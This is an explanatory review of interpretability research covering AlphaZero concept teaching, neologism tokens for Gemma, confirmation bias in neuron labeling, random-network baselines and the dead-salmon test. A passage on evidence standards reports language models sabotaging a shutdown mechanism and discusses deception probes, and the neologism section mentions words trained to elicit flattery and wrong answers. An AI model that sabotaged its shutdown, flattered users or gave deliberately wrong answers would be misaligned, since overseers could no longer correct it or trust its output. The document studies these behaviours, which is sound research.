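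Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

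The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how much the players would have improved without being taught these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players this strong are less susceptible. They call the study a proof of concept. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess study with comparison conditions. Learners saw recommended moves with no explanation, an empty "placebic" explanation or a useful one, and then took a test on new positions.

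Schut and colleagues did have a comparison for the student networks, and it gives some reason to worry about priming. Networks taught with a concept's prototypes did better on that concept than networks taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also did better on the random positions. They therefore learned something general from the prototypes as well, perhaps because the prototypes were harder or more instructive, and the grandmasters could have done the same.

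### What the grandmasters may have learned

The correct answer in this study was AlphaZero's move, so a higher score means that a player predicted AlphaZero's moves better. A player can do this without choosing moves for the same reasons as AlphaZero.

A grandmaster could get credit for matching AlphaZero's move while having a different plan. Before any teaching, one grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero, which counted as correct. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player said that a queen move in it "didn't occur to me" and that they had been concentrating on a different pawn advance. The scoring could also miss learning, because in the last phase grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one, which counted as wrong.

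The best example of apparent success is a concept on which one player's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one puzzle for this concept, the player developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoked a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to the square the player had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. In another, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what these examples have in common.

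They describe the concept in familiar terms, as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. They also drew a graph of its relations to known concepts, which linked it to "space" and "recapture". They think any description in words will resemble existing concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to check. The description fits many good chess plans, and a player who had only learned to "consider quiet moves that break the usual rules" might have found the same two solutions.

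To test whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts, the researchers could mix unseen prototypes of two concepts and ask them which belong together. Players who had learned the concepts should be able to do this, but a general taste for surprising moves wouldn't help. If the players couldn't sort the prototypes but still predicted AlphaZero's moves, they would have learned something useful that the proposed concepts don't describe.

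People can learn from a program without anyone identifying its concepts. Dharna and colleagues cite evidence that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. Players could study AlphaGo's moves and find their own reasons for them.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go a step further and propose coining words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

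1. People and machines divide up the world differently, even where the same word seems to fit both.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine therefore requires ways to refer to its concepts and to convey human ones.
3. Existing words encourage researchers to assume that the machine's concept is the human one.
4. Descriptions made from existing words are too long to use and combine easily.

They conclude that people and machines need new words at a useful level of detail, because a word for the exact state of every unit would hardly ever apply twice and a word as broad as "thing" would convey almost nothing.

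Their example of misleading vocabulary is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. They would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The marked word is more informative than a neutral name like G0034, but it still suggests sentiment and would mislead readers if the unit tracked something else.

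They assume that human and machine concepts differ. They do cite AlphaGo's move 37, but nobody has identified a general concept behind it, and the grandmaster study they cite rests on very few answers. One objection is that the gap will close as models improve. They reply that superhuman machines will widen it, because those machines will do things people don't yet know how to do. But a machine can be superhuman at a task without having any concepts that people lack, as calculators are at arithmetic.

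The claim about long descriptions is more convincing, though it also limits the proposal. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but argue that a short word is far more convenient. A short word like "house" is easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat". But people can only abbreviate a description they already have. Until someone works out what a machine concept is, its new name refers only to a direction in the activations or a set of examples.

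### Three new words for Gemma

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They added a token for a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that token. Each training example paired a prompt containing the word with a preferred and a rejected answer, so the word came to mean whatever made the preferred answer more likely.

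The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length. The ordinary model's answers never fell within the two ranges tested, 400 to 600 words and 600 to 1,000 words. With the new word, they did so much more often.

A second word asked for variety. The researchers had the model guess a number from 1 to 9, where one number was correct. Random guessing finds it within ten tries with probability

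1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

The ordinary model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its average chance of guessing correctly was about 20 percent. The new word raised that chance considerably.

These results are useful for control, but in both cases the researchers taught a human concept to a machine. Only the third experiment tries to teach a machine's concept to people, which is the direction that matters for labels. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word for the answers it rated highly. Asking for "extremely" good answers in this new sense produced an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The researchers still had to use ordinary English to understand what the word meant. They described one answer as effusive and rich in language, and noted that asking for the opposite produced a refusal.

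### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer Gemma model to explain its new words. To check an explanation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 100 percent means the answers differed as much from the model's normal behavior as the training examples did.

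| What the new word was trained to produce | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions, which a stronger model summarized from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, often worked about as well as the new words. This is evidence that those cases didn't need a new word. But a bad description can also pass the test. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but the score doesn't show whether they are wrong in the same way as the training examples.

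Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that seem strange to people but still work. In an early experiment, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to get single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened the answers of a different Google model.

Other synonyms may reflect where a new word's training started more than what the word learned. For the word trained to produce frequent uses of "like", Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. Before training, the researchers had set that word's initial numbers to those of "single". The same starting word could explain why "unique" and "unrivaled" appeared as synonyms for flattery. Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show which synonyms persist.

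Later studies found mixed results even when new words were used only to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another model. For short answers, the two did about equally well, with 95.5 percent for the new word and 94.8 percent for the instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, with 85.7 percent against 69.2. When asked about the new word for these answers, the model sometimes made up other words, such as "poornessily". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used a new token to mark a setting where unsafe behavior was allowed. The token didn't outperform an ordinary prompt, and similar wording could set off the behavior without it. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains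 new tokens from written definitions alone, so it requires a concept that someone can already define.

### Words that people can apply

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a chess model that teaches a player a concept called "super_chess_37" through conversation and puzzles chosen for that player. They acknowledge that such teaching would be hard to evaluate because the player's replies shape the lesson and every conversation is different.

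A newly coined name can be as wrong as a familiar one. It implies a single concept, which hides the problem if the underlying direction mixes two unrelated plans. It also explains nothing unless people can apply it. If two players have learned the network's concept "super_chess_37" from different examples, they should agree on which new positions it fits, and their answers should match the network's activations.

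Another option is to define a concept exactly and name it later. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write chess concepts as short programs that return true or false for a position. A good concept should be true in positions that follow from Stockfish's best move and false in those that follow from a weaker one. It should also be false in "nearby negatives", where play began with the best move but a later mistake lost the advantage. The nearby negatives exposed descriptions that had separated the original examples by accident, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A concept's score is its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position.

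The language model Fable 5 averaged only 3.1 percent when asked directly, but reached 29.6 percent when it first built a collection of concepts tested on 200,000 positions. Some of the concepts that models found this way have no familiar name. One counts the value of the pieces on only the 16 central squares and requires a lead of two points. Another compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Anyone with the program can apply these concepts and will always get the same answer as anyone else.

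Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations built from these concepts in 59.9 percent of 232 comparisons, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev also say that their score doesn't measure whether a concept reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. For example, a two-point lead in the center may help predict which side is better even if Stockfish never computes it.

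## How researchers' expectations shape the labels

Even when concepts are written as programs, people choose which ones to try, which positions to try them on and when a result is good enough. Their expectations can influence all of these choices. The best-known form of this problem is confirmation bias. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson, quoted in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), defined it as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs".

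In a classic experiment published in 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues recount in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only six people were right the first time they announced an answer. On average, these six had tested 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

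Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes". The guess is narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits the guess will get the same answer and none can refute it. But if a guess is broader than the rule, some examples that fit the guess will fail, which is why later psychologists argued that testing such examples isn't always a sign of bias. Similarly, testing a neuron on inputs generated from its label can show that the label is too broad but not that it is too narrow.

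### Where a hunch can enter

Suppose a researcher already believes that the agent in the grid with the green door seeks the exit. This belief could affect the study at six points:

| Decision | How the belief could influence it | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts to look for | Probe for the exit, but not for "green" or "right" | The probes for AlphaZero tested concepts that chess players already had |
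| Which data to use | Use only grids with green doors | Neuron 221 looked like a detector of song titles on questions from Quora |
| Which examples to show | Show the runs that end at the door | Many neuron labels rest on ten or twenty top examples |
| Which tests to run | Move the door, but never repaint it | Only three of 46 claims based on saliency maps came with further experiments |
| When to stop | Stop after the first test the agent passes | Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted cosets |
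| What to call the result | Name some units "exit cells" in the code, then in the paper | McDermott's wishful mnemonics |

None of these cases proves that anyone was biased. AlphaZero's researchers used chess concepts partly because programmers had already written formulas for them, and a researcher with no expectations could also have picked Quora. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter would have to give labelers different expectations and check whether their labels differed. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, note that even the wider field of explainable AI has little empirical research on confirmation bias.

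Much of the literature raises concerns about bias without measuring it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that relying on intuition has already led to misleading conclusions about saliency maps and single neurons. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) warns that researchers will copy whichever explanations people rate highly, so methods will drift toward what people expect. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers admit that when they looked at their own saliency maps, they considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves, and were disappointed if it didn't.

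There are also general reasons to expect researchers to think of human categories first. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review experiments in which people watched simple moving shapes and described them in terms of pursuit, conflict and fear. They add that experts also use such language for AI systems.

### Plausible results from random networks

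Researchers can see how much of a finding comes from their method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. A map that mostly follows the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the network does with those objects.

Automatic labels have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model labeled 100 features, then used the labels to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, labels from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the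 same word received a new random input each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

The labels from the random networks may have been accurate. Most of the features responded to one or a few words, which a random network still passes along in a consistent form. A label such as "the word 'however'" could correctly describe such a feature and be wrong only as a claim about what the network had learned in training. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied words, but the score didn't capture the difference. The problem may be smaller for board games. Heap and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

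Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. Their results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Autoencoder with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
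| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling one of the researchers' three baselines "random" is a little too strong, because it let each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning. Their other experiment avoids this problem because they built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

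#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the statistical test by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same trouble, and propose a test. The researcher applies the same method to a number of random versions of the network and calculates

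*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

The comparison used 20 random networks. If the trained network beats them all, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer statistically significant.

Researchers first probed the language model BERT for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on networks with random weights. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random networks only on the middle layers. In a different model, probes for the geographic location of named places clearly beat the random versions on the final layers. The test therefore removes some findings and keeps others, though with only 20 random networks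 it could easily miss a modest effect.

Information about sentiment can still be present when the test fails, because a random network's activations depend on the words in a review, and words like "awful" are strong evidence of its verdict. But after a failed test, we can't conclude that BERT learned to represent sentiment. The AlphaZero study had already run into the same issue with piece counts, which a probe could recover at any point in training.

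Méloux and colleagues consider beating random networks "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that the usual evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. They propose specifying which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors, then treating the explanation as an estimate and reporting its uncertainty. For the grid agent, "seeks the exit" and "goes to green" would fit equally well if the questions covered only the training grids, but adding questions about grids with repainted doors would distinguish them. This framing is useful, but people would still decide which explanations to allow, so they could leave out one nobody expected.

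### People who read explanations

Experiments on readers provide more direct evidence of bias. Cinà and colleagues cite a field experiment on risk assessment and two studies in the real-estate industry, all of which found confirmation bias when people used explanations of a model's predictions. *HIVE* (2021) showed people an image classifier's predictions with explanations. Participants tended to believe even the wrong predictions, although they were somewhat more confident about the correct ones.

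*HIVE* calls this confirmation bias, but the participants may simply have trusted the computer. The study hid the class names so that people couldn't use prior knowledge. It also had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

Prior beliefs can also make an explanation seem more informative than it is. Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict what the model will answer. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that these predictions are easier when the model behaves as people expect. If the model is mostly correct, someone who knows the right answers can predict most of its answers without the explanation.

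Professionals also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular explanation tools, including SHAP, which gives each input a number for its share of the prediction. The data scientists tended to misuse the tools and rely on them too much. The study doesn't show that expectations caused the misreading, because the charts may just be hard to read.

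In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 90 percent of participants could tell which text an AI had written. Participants who thought AI can't think overrated the logic of the human texts, while those who thought it can think overrated the logic of the AI texts. It isn't clear that these beliefs caused the ratings, and judging an essay differs from labeling a neuron, but the result suggests that a labeler who is skeptical of AI is not necessarily neutral.

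### Language models as labelers

Language models now write most neuron labels, so it matters whether they share people's confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Wason's task to 11 language models (three are counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning). The models mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess, and those that did this less often tended to find more rules.

The researchers then tried instructions designed for people, such as one to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. Among the six models that reasoned first, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. For the other five, the instruction about opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 percent, but an instruction to look for two complementary rules at once lowered it to 13 percent.

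Bias also explains only part of the failures. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate at finding rules rose from 33 to 41 percent. The model also appeared more biased, because its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also found that a high share of fitting tests strongly predicted failure, but its designers had chosen a task in which such tests would rarely help.

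Neither study examined neuron labels, which can be too broad as well as too narrow. Labeling systems like the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) propose a label, test it and refine it. Researchers could use the logs to count how often these systems try text that should leave the neuron inactive. To check for bias, they could also start the same system with different wrong labels for a neuron and see whether the final labels still differ.

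### Three levels of evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply many of these concerns to research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as "deception" or "self-preservation". They don't reject such terms, but they want researchers to state which of three levels of evidence they have:

- Behavioral evidence shows that a model does something that fits a stated definition, such as agreeing with a user's false belief.
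- Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably has an important effect, such as misleading people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens, using interventions and tests of other explanations.

In the terms used for the grid agent, behavioral evidence bears on fit, and causal-mechanistic evidence bears on use and procedure. A successful probe alone doesn't establish any of the three levels. Establishing one level doesn't necessarily establish another, since a study can identify a narrow cause without showing any wider harm.

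Under one checklist, researchers write down two to five alternative explanations for a behavior and then test them. Its example is language models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation attributed much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

Three small experiments support their case. When they scored the same answers with different judge models and cutoffs, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. When they trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so a model can reach that rate without being trained on anything harmful. In the third experiment, two probes for deception often raised false alarms on honest text, including sarcasm and an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line.

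#### Replies to the demand for evidence

Gupta and colleagues consider the objections that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous if the harm is severe, and that opponents of regulation delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels by calling for more evidence. They reply that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes that evidence as settled. This is a fairly good reply, because a regulator can act on a risk without knowing whether "self-preservation" is the right name for it.

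Another objection is that words like "deception" are efficient and help researchers know what to look for. Gupta and colleagues would keep them but require a concrete definition in each study. This solution is less satisfactory because many readers will see the word and never read the definition. Mitchell made the same complaint about benchmarks with "reading comprehension" in their names.

Others worry that strict standards would stifle exploration. Gupta and colleagues accept exploratory work if researchers clearly mark it as such. For a neuron label, this could be as simple as "candidate label, based on 20 examples".

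### Denying a concept because the network is different

Researchers can be too cautious about using human labels. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers can wrongly deny that a language model has an ability.

One expectation that shapes labels has been called "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it works differently from a person. A model that looks up memorized sums can't add, because it fails on new ones, but a model with a general method can, even if no person uses that method. For example, some networks do modular addition by placing numbers around circles. Hardly anyone adds this way, but "it adds" is a correct label for what the networks compute. "It carries the one" would be a mislabel, because it names a human procedure the networks don't use.

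The other mistake is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when an incidental feature of the task may have caused it. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

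It can be hard to decide which of a task's demands are incidental to the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles about how one string of letters should change by analogy with another, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models of that time did poorly without tools. If counting is incidental, supplying the positions should restore performance. Without a test like this, a defender of the models could excuse any failure by naming some other skill the task required.

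Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human cognition is the only reasonable standard, since models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement. For example, it would be chauvinistic to deny that the Go program KataGo can judge groups just because its method is unlike ours. But it would also be a mistake to ignore its failures on loops, which are evidence of how far the ability extends, however it works.

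### How well the safeguards work

To test a safeguard properly, an experimenter would give it to some labelers and not others, then compare how well each group's labels predict new behavior. No one seems to have run this experiment on any of the safeguards below, though some have exposed mistakes in practice.

Stating rival labels in advance has a good record, as when the CoinRun researchers ruled out that the agent was heading for the wall. But a list of rivals can omit the right one, and a researcher can fill it with weak ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, who cite the dispute over permutation networks as a reason for having clear criteria, suggest preferring explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* by

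log *P*(observations | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. This discourages patches such as "it seeks the exit, except when the door is red". However, the score can also favor familiar labels. If *k* counts English words, "exit" costs one word and "whatever stands out from the floor" costs six, even if the network computes the second more easily.

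The BERT study partly tested blind labeling. Its annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, but the study had no unblinded group for comparison. Another form of blinding is to hide familiar names. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) replaced class names such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to limit the influence of what participants already knew. With a Go or chess program, hiding the meaning of a position from an expert would be harder.

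Random-network baselines have the most evidence behind them, since they have repeatedly shown that a high score didn't depend on training. But they can't help researchers choose between labels for something the network did learn, because an agent that seeks coins and one that runs right would both differ from a random agent.

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after many published results failed to replicate, and Méloux and colleagues recommend it for research on networks. Studies of people who read explanations already use it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) recorded in advance which features of two imaginary animals the network used, so nobody could redefine a correct answer later. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) committed to analyzing all 128 participants and separately reported results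 for the 75 who passed every attention and honesty check. These studies show that preregistration is practical, but not that it leads to better labels. It also suits a planned test, such as moving a coin, much better than an open-ended search through neurons.

Independent replication has changed conclusions, most clearly when a second team examined the permutation networks. It can also show how much a method's results depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same part of the same language model, changing only the random seed. In one case, 30 percent of the features were shared. A label for a feature that was not shared might still be accurate, but it would be hard to argue that the network itself uses that feature. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they used the same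 data and list of concepts, because they may have repeated the same mistake.

#### Semantic match

Cinà and colleagues proposed semantic match to prevent confirmation bias. They imagine a doctor who sees that a model's explanation highlights fat in the liver and assumes that the model recognizes fatty liver, because a doctor looking there would. Their procedure replaces this impression with a hypothesis of the form "if *A*, then *B*". For example, if a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80 percent of the contribution should fall on the crossing. The researcher then measures how closely the explanations resemble one that satisfies the hypothesis, and checks whether this resemblance separates the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't.

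Cinà and colleagues used SHAP explanations in four experiments. The most convincing involved two models that answer questions about a text. One had trained only on texts with the answer in the first sentence, and the measures correctly distinguished it from the other. In another experiment, a network judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it. Only the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape determine the answer, but together they received less than half of the SHAP contribution. Cinà and colleagues say this proves the network relied on misleading correlations. But the network was right 91.5 percent of the time, which would be difficult without using the red shape. The SHAP values may not have accurately reflected what the network used, and the researchers list dependence on faithful explanations as a limitation.

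The procedure is also vulnerable to the bias it targets. In an experiment on artificial data, the explanations at first seemed inconsistent, with a median distance of 0.20. When the researchers excluded an irrelevant input from the distance measure, the median fell to 0.09. The change was justified because they had built the data and knew which inputs mattered. A researcher with a real network wouldn't know this, and could keep adjusting the measure until the favored hypothesis matched. Choosing the measure in advance would help. All four experiments tested models, not people, so they don't show whether the procedure would help the doctor reach a better conclusion.
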